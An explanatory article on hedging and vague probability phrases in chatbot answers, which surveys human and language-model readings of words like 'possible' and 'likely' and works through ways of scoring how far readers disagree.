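# Hedging and vague probability language in AI answers, and how to measure it

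## What makes a hedged answer uninterpretable?

Hedging means qualifying a statement to show less than full commitment to it. People often hedge, and so do large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with phrases like "probably", "it may be that" and "there is a real possibility". Some of these phrases tell the reader roughly how far to rely on the statement. Others leave two careful readers of the same sentence with different ideas of what is being claimed, or of how likely the claim is meant to be.

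Suppose a homeowner finds a leak behind the bathroom wall and asks a chatbot whether to pay for a structural inspection. The chatbot answers, "There is a real plausibility that the leak has affected the structure." This answer is relevant and sounds careful, but the homeowner cannot use it to decide.

The first problem is the word "affected", which could describe a floor joist with a damp patch or one that has rotted through. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026), an encyclopedia entry, discusses words such as "good" and "intelligent", which leave open both which qualities count and how to weigh them against each other. "Affected" leaves the same things open, since moisture, loss of strength and cost of repair could all count. An inspector who found only surface mold might therefore report that the model had been right, or that it had been wrong.

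Nor does the sentence fix a time or a condition. The homeowner may want to know what someone would find on opening the wall this week, or what will happen by next winter if nobody repairs the pipe. Then there is the probability. "A real plausibility" could stand for 10% or for 60%, and "real" seems to push the figure up without showing from where. (How far apart actual readers put such phrases is a matter for experiment.)

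The last thing missing from the answer is its evidence. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) adopt a scheme from linguistics that splits the meaning of words like "may" and "must" into two parts: the speaker's evidence and the speaker's commitment, which ranges from neutral through partial to full support. The leak sentence expresses an unclear degree of commitment and no evidence. If the model had added "because the drip has gone on for six months and you describe the floor as soft", the homeowner could at least have replied that the floor was soft before the leak began.

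### The basic terms

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens or qualifies the speaker's commitment to a statement. A *probability phrase* is a hedge that describes in words how likely something is, such as "likely" or "a real possibility". "In my view" is a hedge but not a probability phrase. A *definite claim* is a statement for which one can say what would make it true or false, and by when. "A surveyor who opens the wall this month will find at least one joist that needs replacing" is a definite claim, even if it is false or the speaker is unsure of it.

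A statement is *uninterpretable* when competent readers disagree about what it claims, or how probable the claim is meant to be, in a way that would lead them to act differently. Without the condition about action, nearly every sentence in ordinary English would be uninterpretable. Suppose a homeowner can pay $500 for an inspection that will find any rot, and finding rot now saves $5,000 in later repairs. The inspection is worth its price if the probability of rot is above 500/5,000, or 10%. This 10% is the homeowner's *decision threshold*, the probability above which a person should act, given the consequences of acting and of not acting. Two readers who take a phrase to mean 30% and 70% would both pay for the inspection, but two who take it to mean 5% and 15% would choose differently, even though their estimates are closer.

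So the same phrase can be clear enough for one decision and useless for another. This makes grading the phrase itself slightly awkward, since a model writing for strangers seldom has information about their decision thresholds. A general-purpose measure has to fall back on *reader spread*, which is how far apart different readers' probabilities for the same statement are.

### Uncertain, vague, ambiguous, general, or refused

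People use "vague" as a complaint about several different things, and the remedy depends on which of them they have met.

Uncertainty is a limit on what a speaker knows, and the speaker can describe it exactly. "There is a 40 to 60% chance that a surveyor would find rot in the joists" expresses a lot of doubt, but its meaning is clear. Égré makes the same point with the phrase "two or four or six". A speaker who says this does not know which number is right, but the conditions under which the phrase is true are precise.

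Vagueness is a property of the words themselves. Someone who has counted Mary's siblings knows whether she has 11, but may still not know whether she has "many". In Égré's account, "tall" means something like "of a height above *t*", where the language leaves the threshold *t* open and different people set it differently. "Possibly" can be read the same way, as "with a probability above *t*". A reader told that there is possibly rot in the joists has to supply their own threshold.

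Vague words still carry information. Égré describes a Bayesian view, in which understanding a statement means revising probabilities. On this view, learning that someone is taller than 173 cm rules out every height below that, while learning that someone is tall rules out none but shifts the listener's expectations upward. Vague words also let speakers stay truthful when they are unsure, and "around 70" conveys a rough probability distribution that would be tedious to spell out. This is a fair defense of vague wording when a model has no grounds for writing "43%", but it supports "around 40%" better than "a real plausibility", because "around 40%" at least gives the reader a central value.

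An ambiguous answer has two or more distinct readings. "All the joists are not rotten" can mean that none of them is rotten or that some are sound, and a homeowner who picks the wrong reading makes an expensive mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. "Bat" is ambiguous but not obviously vague, while "bald" seems vague but not ambiguous. Égré draws the line less sharply. He counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible readings are close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas the two meanings of "bat" are far apart. The homeowner would follow up an ambiguous answer by asking which reading was meant, and a vague one by asking for a cut-off.

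A general statement covers many possibilities, and readers can tell that it does. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man announces a visit to one of his sisters without saying which, and nobody misunderstands him. "The joists will need replacing some time this century" is general in this sense. It is a definite claim, because anyone around at the end of the century can check it. But it has low *specificity* (the number of possibilities a claim rules out), so it is of little use to someone deciding about an inspection this month. The encyclopedia notes that many cognitive linguists use "vagueness" for generality too.

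Finally, a refusal such as "I can't judge the state of your joists from a description" makes no claim about the joists, and the homeowner knows this and can ask someone else. The leak sentence may contain hardly more information, but it looks like an answer, so the homeowner may not notice how little it contains.

One sentence can have several of these faults. In the leak sentence, "plausibility" and "affected" are both vague. The sentence is also general about which part of the house is at risk, and arguably ambiguous, since "the structure" can mean the load-bearing frame or the whole building.

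### Two kinds of hedge

Linguists first studied hedges as words that blur what a sentence is about. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, used the name for words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", such as "sort of", "loosely speaking", "very" and "technically". He analyzed them with fuzzy sets, in which a thing belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. By his rough estimate, an American man of 5'11" is tall to degree 0.8. "Sort of" raises the low and middle values and lowers the highest, so "A chicken is sort of a bird" comes out true or nearly so, while "A robin is sort of a bird" comes out false because a robin is fully a bird.

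"Technically", by contrast, means in Lakoff's analysis that a thing meets the definition of a category but fails some other important criterion. "The leak has technically affected the structure" would suggest that water has reached the wood but there is little to worry about. In each case the hedge changes what would make the sentence true.

Later writers extended the term "hedge" to expressions that weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing its content. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied talk among doctors in a pediatric intensive-care unit. Viadrina's *Hedging*, a survey of the linguistic literature, describes their distinction between *approximators*, which change the content of a claim, and *shields*, which change only the speaker's commitment to it. "His feet were sort of blue" contains an approximator, and "I think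 his feet were blue" contains a shield. If a model tells a homeowner "The leak has sort of affected the structure", the homeowner can't tell what happened to the joists. If it says "I think the leak has affected the structure", the homeowner also can't tell how sure the model is.

The philosopher Peter van Elswyk argues in *Hedging in discourse* that a bare statement signals by default that the speaker knows it to be true, and that a shield replaces this signal with a weaker one. "How do you know?" is a natural reply to "The monstera wilted" but an odd one to "The monstera wilted, I think". Whether a phrase hedges also depends on the question. "It could have" is a hedge if the homeowner asked whether the leak has reached the joists, but a full answer if the question was whether such a leak could have reached them. Van Elswyk adds that a speaker can hedge with somebody else's doubt, as in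 "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted". A chatbot that writes "Some builders would suspect rot" does this without giving its own estimate of how likely rot is.

The linguist John Skelton objected in 1988 that the division between approximators and shields holds only in the abstract, as a description of sentences and not of how people use them, and Viadrina agrees. In use, both kinds make a statement harder to contradict. The objection is good as an account of why people hedge, but it has less force for a reader, who still needs to know whether to ask "affected how?" or "how likely?".

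According to the same survey, words become hedges only in context, and some linguists count even passives and impersonal constructions as hedges. No complete list of hedges is therefore possible. A program that measured hedging by counting listed words would flag "Yes, it could" even where that is a full answer, and might well miss "Some builders would suspect rot".

### Terms for judging a model

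*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of statements that turn out true. If a model attaches "70%" to a hundred statements and about seventy are true, it is well calibrated for those statements. Checking this requires definite claims and confidence stated either as a number or in words that readers agree correspond to one, so nobody could score the leak answer as right or wrong. A well-calibrated answer can still be uninformative. If one leak in five reaches the joists, a model that gives every homeowner a figure of 20% is well calibrated but provides no information specific to any one house.

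*Intrinsic confidence* is how sure the model is, estimated from how often its repeated answers agree. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If a researcher asks the leak question twenty times and the model answers "the joists are damaged" fourteen times, the estimate is 70%. Li and colleagues list this as one of several approaches. Others use the probabilities that the model assigns to its output, examine its internal states, or ask it to state its confidence. A model can repeat the same mistake all twenty times, so agreement doesn't prove that an answer is accurate.

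Comparing intrinsic confidence with wording requires a measure of the answer's *decisiveness*, the probability that a reader would give the statement from its wording alone. A model has *faithful calibration* when decisiveness matches intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is true. In the example above, "The joists are almost certainly damaged" would be unfaithful, because six of the twenty answers contradicted the claim of damage. Li and colleagues caution that much research in this area assumes models have already learned what words like "may" mean and only need to learn when to use them.

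Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's text. They might give it the leak answer and ask what probability the wording conveys. The judge's output is then one more interpretation of "plausibility", and its scores are reliable only to the extent that they match those of human readers.

### Two tests

An answer can fail the homeowner in two ways, and each needs its own test. First, it may not make a definite claim. The test for this is whether people who read the answer separately write down the same observation, with the same date, as what would prove it true or false. Second, readers may disagree about the probability it expresses. The test for this is how close their estimates are when each of them puts a number on the answer, and several formulas can score that closeness.

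| Answer | Is there a definite claim? | Would readers agree on the probability? |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a 40 to 60% chance that a surveyor who opens the wall this month will find a joist that needs replacing." | Yes | Yes |
| "Possibly a surveyor who opens the wall this month will find a joist that needs replacing." | Yes | Doubtful |
| "There is a 70% chance that the leak has affected the structure." | No | On the number, but not on what it is the probability of |
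| "There is a real plausibility that the leak has affected the structure." | No | Doubtful |

The problem is easiest to overlook in the answer with "70%", because a number looks precise. It is also why we should look for a definite claim before asking readers for probabilities. Suppose one reader of the original leak sentence puts the probability at 90% and another at 2%. They may disagree about what "a real plausibility" means. But the first may have been thinking of damp and the second of a collapsing floor, in which case a better probability phrase would not have brought their estimates closer.

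## What probability do people and models read into the same phrase?

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies wrote in a joint estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union or its satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said that he personally had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

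Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had gone over the sentence together, and because they agreed on the wording, none of them had noticed how much their odds differed. Kent began to wonder whether the previous five months of estimates had the same problem.

The story is imperfect evidence about language, because the board members may have disagreed about Yugoslavia as well as about the phrase, and they may have chosen "serious possibility" simply because all of them could accept it. To find out what a phrase means to people, a researcher has to remove the event, or at least keep it the same for everyone. In a *word-to-number experiment*, the researcher shows people a phrase, asks each person what probability it conveys, from 0 to 100%, and looks at how far apart the answers are.

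### Kent's scale

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to prevent a repeat by assigning fixed odds to a few phrases. They first listed eleven phrases and gave each a number, but the distinctions were too fine for the evidence analysts usually have. They then started over, choosing the numbers first, and kept five levels.

| Phrase | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87 to 99% |
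| Probable | 75% | 63 to 87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40 to 60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20 to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2 to 12% |

Probabilities between 12% and 20% have no phrase of their own. Some colleagues laughed at the chart and others argued against it, and Kent gave up on getting the agencies to agree on a fixed vocabulary. (Whether readers take up a published scale is a separate matter.)

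He deliberately left "possible" out of the five steps. He wanted analysts to keep the word for events that they could neither rule out nor put odds on, so his first rule was that it should never take an adjective. He also knew that people use "possible" in everyday speech for a low probability, somewhere below 40%, 30% or 20%. An adjective like "serious" raises that probability, but nobody can tell by how much.

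Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", liked expressions such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" for the flavor they add to a sentence. Kent replied that this flavor comes from hinting at odds without having to give any. The same complaint could be made about the homeowner's "real plausibility".

### How far apart readers are

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark reports a survey he ran at about the same time inside the American government, with answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts saw 41 expressions without context and chose a probability for each, in steps of ten percentage points, or marked it as not applicable. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people answered within ten points of the most common answer.

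Sixteen of the 41 phrases passed. "Probably" passed easily, with 90% of analysts within ten points of 75%. "Serious possibility" failed. The most common answer was 60%, but only 49% of analysts came within ten points of it, and the main body of answers ran from 25% to 95% with two separate peaks. The analysts disagreed this much without estimating the odds of an invasion, so Kent's fellow board members had probably disagreed at least partly about what the phrase meant.

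When someone marked several adjacent figures, Wark recorded the average. Kent thought that "possible" covered everything from 10% to 90%, so Wark would have recorded his answer as 50%. In a survey that averages answers this way, a recorded 50% can mean either that the person reads the word as an even chance or that they think it gives no odds at all.

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, combined 20 studies of 52 expressions, with mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers as participants. For most expressions, the average answer varied only modestly across studies. "Possible" was an exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe one group of readers near zero and another near 50%. This roughly fits Kent's two uses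 of the word. Readers who take "possible" to mean "unlikely, but don't rule it out" give a low number, while those who take it to mean only "not ruled out" have no reason to choose a number away from the middle of the scale.

Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" moves a phrase's probability about halfway to the nearest end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, "very likely" should mean about 85%. This works because "likely" already points toward one end. "Possible" doesn't point clearly toward either, so adding "real" or "serious" to it has a much less predictable effect.

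*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), a more recent review, combines results from 21 articles dating from 1967 to 2018, with 11 to 683 participants each. It covers the 35 expressions that at least four investigations had tested. The average probabilities people assigned to them are spread fairly evenly, from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". Vogel and colleagues describe this as a consensus across studies, but they also report that for 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. Seven of the studies were set in a medical context, but only one of the 21 articles had patients as participants.

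Studies can also agree on the average probability people assign to a phrase even when individual readers disagree widely. If half the people in every study read a phrase as 20% and half as 80%, every study will report an average of 50%. That average doesn't show how a single reader, such as the homeowner, will interpret the phrase. Earlier research that Vogel and colleagues cite suggests that each person uses these phrases fairly consistently, and that people in different countries rank them in much the same order but attach quite different numbers to them.

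The largest open collection of individual answers comes from the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski. Before his study, the largest he could find covered just over a hundred people. *CAPphrase* (2026) presents the results of his online quiz, in which more than 5,000 people compared pairs of phrases and then gave a probability for each of 19 phrases in random order. The figures below come from a summary of his data by Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, covering 5,174 people. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their average.

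| Phrase | Median answer | Range of the middle 80% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About even | 50% | 50 to 50% | 3.7 |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90 to 99% | 5.8 |
| Likely | 75% | 60 to 85% | 10.3 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5 to 30% | 11.3 |
| Might happen | 40% | 15 to 60% | 17.7 |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25 to 80% | 20.5 |

"Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of all 19 phrases, about twice that of "likely". Kucharski points out in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that British officials define the phrase as 40 to 50%. The median reader in his quiz put it above that range. "Could happen", "may happen" and "might happen" all had medians near 40% and nearly as much spread. When people had to say whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely, they split almost evenly.

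The people who took the quiz volunteered, and most were native English speakers. Many were highly educated, and the largest groups lived in Britain and the United States. A sample from the general public might well disagree more. Americans gave figures only about 1.03 times as high as British people did for the same phrase, so nationality doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Some of the spread also comes from mistakes. Kucharski removes extreme answers before his own analysis because a few people seem to have misread phrases such as "highly unlikely" as their opposites. The figures from Thimons include those answers, so the range of the middle 80% is a safer guide than the standard deviation.

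The homeowner's decision threshold for the $500 inspection was 10%. Readings of "unlikely" run from 5% to 30%, so some readers would pay and others wouldn't. About nine in ten readers take "realistic possibility" to mean 25% or more, and all of them would pay. If the inspection cost $2,500, the threshold would be 50%. Then nearly everyone told "unlikely" would skip the inspection, and readers told "realistic possibility" would disagree about whether to pay.

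### The phrases nearest to "a real plausibility"

Wark, Vogel and colleagues, and Kucharski did not include "a real plausibility" in their lists, and Petridis and colleagues did not give it to models. The closest measured phrase is "real possibility", which Andrew and Michael Mauboussin included in an online survey of about 1,700 people. Answers for that phrase ranged from roughly 20% to 80%.

| Phrase | Who answered | Typical reading | Spread among readers |
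|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious possibility" | 240 analysts (Wark) | 60% (most common) | 25 to 95% |
| "Real possibility" | About 1,700 people (Mauboussin and Mauboussin) | No single figure | Roughly 20 to 80% |
| "Realistic possibility" | 5,174 people (Kucharski) | 60% (median) | 25 to 80% |
| "Reasonably possible" | Four studies (Vogel and colleagues) | 62% (average) | Averages only |

The surveys summarize their spreads in different ways, so the last column allows only a rough comparison. In the surveys that report a central figure, "possibility" with a strengthening adjective means about 60%, but individual readers' estimates differ by 50 points or more. There is only weak evidence that readers interpret "reasonably possible" more consistently. The four studies of it had similar averages, but that is a small number of studies, and averages don't show how far the readers within each study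 disagreed.

It's a reasonable guess, but not certain, that "a real plausibility" conveys about the same probability as similar phrases. People often call a story plausible when it is coherent, whether or not they think it happened. A homeowner might accept that water could plausibly run from the pipe to the joists and still think it probably hadn't.

### What shifts a reading

Surveys that show a phrase by itself may miss the effect of the sentence around it. Wark tested for this effect by putting some of the expressions back into 17 sentences from real intelligence documents, with the names changed. The most common answers moved by no more than ten points. He treated this result cautiously because people may have used what they knew about the countries concerned, and some of the sentences were long and confusing. Mosteller and Youtz also describe the effects of context as mild. Both findings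 are about typical answers, so context could still cause larger shifts in particular cases.

People tend to read a higher probability into a word like "possible" when the outcome is severe. Psychologists call this the severity bias and have shown it mostly with medical examples. It may be partly due to politeness, because listeners who suspect that a speaker is softening bad news will adjust their estimate upward. Readers could therefore infer a higher probability from a chatbot's "possibly the floor is unsafe" than from "possibly the wall is damp", even if the chatbot assigned both the same probability.

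Readers' own expectations also affect the probability they read into a phrase. If the homeowner knows that most houses on the street have had rotten joists, they will probably take "a chance of rot" to mean a higher figure than they would in a new building. In an experiment by Belem and colleagues (2024), summarized by Petridis and colleagues, people judged how confident a speaker was. The number they gave for the same expression depended partly on whether they themselves believed the statement. Models showed the same effect much more strongly.

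Negative wording affects both the number readers assign to a phrase and what they pay attention to. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found that positive expressions such as "likely" generally lie closer to 50% than their negatives. Kucharski's data show the same pattern, with "likely" 25 points above the middle of the scale and "unlikely" 30 points below it.

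According to Petridis and colleagues, Smithson and colleagues found that negative wording also makes readers' numbers less precise. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues found the same in a larger sample of the general public. The difference is slight in Kucharski's data, where the standard deviation is 11.3 for "unlikely" and 10.3 for "likely", and nearly equal for "improbable" and "probable".

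Probability phrases also direct attention, an effect that is harder to see in a table of numbers. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) calls this *directionality*. "A chance" and "a possibility" draw attention to the event happening, while "a doubt" draws attention to its not happening. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change requires negative terms for low probabilities, such as "unlikely" for anything below 33%. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* argues against this policy because of what such terms imply. The homeowner may take a 20% risk of rot as a reason to look if the chatbot calls it "a chance", but as a reason not to bother if the chatbot calls it "unlikely".

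Teigen uses such findings to criticize the idea that words are poor substitutes for numbers. He has a point, since a reader can take more from a phrase than a survey of percentages will record. Even so, "a real plausibility" draws the homeowner's attention to possible damage without indicating whether the risk is 20% or 80%.

### How models read the same words

Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model by asking it for a number many times. In August 2026 Petridis and colleagues published a test of 19 models, from small ones such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain". Each prompt contained one expression, explained the scale and asked for a single whole number, and each model answered ten times. The researchers stated in the prompt that higher numbers meant more likely, because some models had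 reversed the scale in early trials. They compared the models' answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled.

As a group, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave nearly identical figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Their figures for the other expressions were somewhat higher than people's. This upward shift was about two points larger on average for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but Petridis and colleagues call that difference suggestive because the statistical evidence is borderline.

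The gap was by far the largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The models also disagreed with each other most on this word. The human average may describe hardly anyone if one group of readers takes "possible" to mean a probability near zero and another takes it to mean one near 50%. The models' 51% would then be close to the second group's answer, despite being 14 points from the human average. It is also close to the 50% that Wark's analysts gave most often for "possibly".

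The models treated opposites more symmetrically than people do. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their probabilities would add up to 100%. They add up to 85% for people and about 96% for the models. For "probable" and "improbable", the totals are 84% for people and about 91% for the models. So a model may use "unlikely" for a 25% risk when a typical reader would take the word to mean a lower probability.

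Petridis and colleagues therefore warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may assume a lower probability than the model gives for that word. The warning assumes that when a model uses "unlikely" in an answer, the word stands for in effect the same probability as when the model is asked to define it. Their experiment doesn't show this, and how often a model is right when it uses a phrase is a different measurement.

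The researchers also asked the models to give a short reason with each number. This made most models' answers steadier but increased the differences between models. For "possible", however, the answers of several stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, became more varied. These models may have been switching between the two meanings that divide human readers, but the researchers had too few answers to test this.

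Two smaller models made stranger errors. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50%, and once 90%. gpt-oss-20b once answered 1% for "almost certain" because it was estimating how likely anyone was to type the prompt. Anyone who uses a model to put numbers on phrases should also read some of its reasons, since a strange number can come from a misunderstood task.

An earlier experiment had less favorable results. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 123 people who had answered a survey on social media. The experiment used 17 phrases, placed in short passages. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from people's on 11 of the phrases, and GPT-4's on 12. GPT-4's median differed from people's by 15 points for "likely" and 10 points for "unlikely". Its answers did not differ significantly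 from people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

Tang and colleagues then varied the gender of the person in the passages. Replacing "he" with "she" made no reliable difference to either model's answers. The models' answers did vary less when the passage was about a man or a woman than when it was neutral, and for some phrases, such as "highly likely", the models gave the same number every time. The researchers say in their overview that gendered passages moved the models' answers further from people's, but their detailed comparisons show much the same gaps as with neutral passages.

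Most of the GPT models' answers changed little when the questions were in Chinese. The probability given for "highly likely" moved by 10 points, and the one for "we doubt" moved by 65 points for GPT-3.5 and 40 for GPT-4. The large shift for "we doubt" suggests a translation problem. The common Chinese verb *huáiyí* can mean either "doubt" or "suspect", which would put the probability on opposite sides of 50%. ERNIE-4, a model trained mostly on Chinese text, also differed from the survey of English speakers by 40 points on "we doubt". A match between model and human readings in English is therefore weak evidence that they match in other languages.

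Both research teams studied how models interpret the words themselves. In ordinary use, a phrase is attached to a claim and often to a speaker, and Belem and colleagues studied that situation. Suppose the homeowner pastes in a report saying that the inspector thinks rot is unlikely, and asks the chatbot how worried the inspector seems. The answer should depend only on the inspector's words. According to the summary by Petridis and colleagues, models generally read these phrases much as people do, but they give a higher probability when they believe the statement themselves and a lower one when they don't. A chatbot that expects rot would therefore tend to overstate the inspector's worry.

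### From a number to a phrase and back

A model that answers the homeowner has to do the reverse of these tests and put its degree of confidence into words. Petridis and colleagues examined both directions together in what they call a *roundtrip test*. They gave a model a number, such as 70, and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model that phrase and asked what number it meant. If the model returned 75, the roundtrip error was 5 points. Each model did this 150 times, with starting numbers drawn at random from 0 to 100.

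A model that ignored the number and always converted the phrase back to 50 would be wrong by 25 points on average, so an error of 25 or more means that the phrases carried no useful information. Even a perfectly consistent model makes some errors if it has few phrases. If its phrases convert back to *k* different numbers, spaced evenly along the scale, the average error is at least 25/*k*, or about 2.8 points when *k* = 9.

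| Model | Average roundtrip error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

GPT-5.4 used phrases that came back as only nine different numbers, so its error of 5.0 was not far above the minimum. The last four models in the table did worse than if they had always returned 50. To test whether their answers were entirely random, the researchers shuffled each model's final numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times and checked how often a shuffled set did as well as the real one. For Mistral 7B this happened about one time in ten, so its results could have been due to chance. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family in nearly every comparison, but the test included only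 a few models from each family.

A low roundtrip error shows that a model is consistent with itself, but not that people would understand the phrase in the same way. A model that described 80% as "unlikely" and then read "unlikely" as 80% would get a perfect score. The word-to-number test shows that none of the models did anything like this, but the example illustrates why a developer needs both tests.

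Tang and colleagues had given GPT-4 a harder version, in which it had to work out the probability before choosing the words. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked whether the next one would be "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" below 99. Twelve of the 20 heights were below 99, so a careful reader would estimate about 60%. GPT-4 did better than chance on all four measures of consistency, but fell well short of perfect on most. It scored high on one measure by choosing the same phrase however the probability changed, and its score dropped steeply when the researchers stopped accepting this. Asking it to reason step by step significantly improved its score on only one measure.

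*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) reports a larger test with nine models. The researchers simulated a forecasting program that gave each prediction, such as the chance of a flood or a cancer diagnosis, as 100 sampled probabilities. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers scored how well the order of the phrases matched the order of the numbers, with a deduction for phrases that a model never used. They call this score calibration, but it doesn't measure whether forecasts come true.

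GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood and picked the same phrase every time it saw the same numbers. Most of the other models scored far lower. Seven of them had 8 billion parameters or fewer or came from older, cheaper lines. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the phrases with published expert definitions, GPT-5.4 was off by an average of 8 points, and the weaker models by 24 to 41.

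For the certainty of the forecast, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 got 0.37. The models kept using middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", even when the prompt stated the relevant figures. The test may exaggerate this failure because the simulated forecasts were all fairly precise. Even the least precise had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, so a person might reasonably call every one of them "somewhat certain". When the researchers ranked the forecasts by their variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. They also acknowledge that their deduction for unused phrases may penalize a model for sensible caution.

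### Do models follow people or diverge from them?

The results of Petridis and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In both experiments, the models match people at the ends of the scale and at "about even" but differ from them on many of the words in between. Petridis and colleagues conclude that models track human readings closely, while Tang and colleagues stress how often the two differ. For "probable", the statistical test that Tang and colleagues used counted a median difference of 5 points between GPT-3.5 and people as a divergence, although two curves 5 points apart look close together on a graph running from 0 to 100.

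Ranking the phrases correctly is also a fairly easy test, since people who disagree about the numbers largely agree about the order. Passing it shows that a model has learned which phrases are stronger, but a homeowner with a threshold of 10% needs to know whether "unlikely" means 5% or 20%.

The experiments differ in other ways that make them hard to compare directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are much older than GPT-5.5, though newer models don't always do better. GPT-3.5 was closer to people than GPT-4 in most of the comparisons by Tang and colleagues. The human averages in the 2026 test come from studies done before 1990, so changes in how people use the words could explain part of the gap. Petridis and colleagues also used only one wording for each prompt and didn't check whether a paraphrase would change the answers.

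Even the direction of the models' error is unsettled. Petridis and colleagues found that models attach higher numbers to most phrases than people do. Such a model would be expected to choose slightly weak phrases when it starts from a number, because it assigns "likely" a higher probability than its reader does. But Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that all nine models they tested tended to choose phrases that were too strong. For GPT-5.4 the bias was only about one point, so the conflict mostly concerns small models that do badly at the task. The evidence doesn't yet support a standard correction, such as subtracting ten points whenever a chatbot writes "unlikely".

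The most important difference between models and people is in how much their answers vary, which averages can't show. Ten answers from one model come from a single reader and are often identical, while a survey of 5,000 people has 5,000 readers. An LLM judge that put "realistic possibility" at 60% every time would match the median in Kucharski's quiz, but its consistency would make the phrase look perfectly clear. In the quiz, about one person in ten took the phrase to mean 25% or less, and about one in ten took it to mean 80% or more.

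## How can the clarity of a probability phrase be scored?

Suppose a chatbot tells five people in one answer that the chance of rotten joists is "about even", and in another that rot is "a real plausibility". Each person writes down the probability they think each phrase conveys. The numbers below are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Phrase | Readers' answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Concentration | Readers above a 40% threshold |
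|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About even" | 48, 50, 50, 50, 52% | 50% | 1.3 points | About 1,560 | 5 of 5 |
| "A real plausibility" | 15, 30, 50, 65, 80% | 48% | 23 points | 3.6 | 3 of 5 |

These two phrases look like near-synonyms if you compare only their averages, but the last three columns show how different they are. All three columns measure how much readers agree, though they can rank phrases differently.

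### Spread, concentration and split decisions

The standard deviation is the most familiar measure of reader spread. For "a real plausibility", the answers lie 33, 18, 2, 17 and 32 points from the mean of 48. The squares of these distances average 546, so the standard deviation is the square root of 546, or about 23 points.

*Concentration* comes from fitting a curve to the answers. A *Beta distribution* is a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, and here its height shows how common each probability is among readers. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine its shape. Its mean is α/(α + β) and its concentration is α + β. The easiest way to fit one, called the *method of moments*, is to choose the curve with the same mean *m* and variance *v* (the square of the standard deviation) as the readers' answers. This gives:

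concentration = *m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1

For "a real plausibility", *m* is 0.48 and *v* is 0.0546, so the concentration is 0.2496/0.0546 − 1, or about 3.6. For "about even", *v* is only 0.00016 and the concentration is about 1,560. A flat curve, on which every probability is equally common, has α = β = 1 and a concentration of 2, so "a real plausibility" scores only a little higher than a phrase to which readers assign numbers at random.

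Some researchers divide by the number of readers minus one when calculating the variance. This lowers the two concentrations to about 1,250 and 2.7, so figures from small groups are comparable only if the researchers used the same formula.

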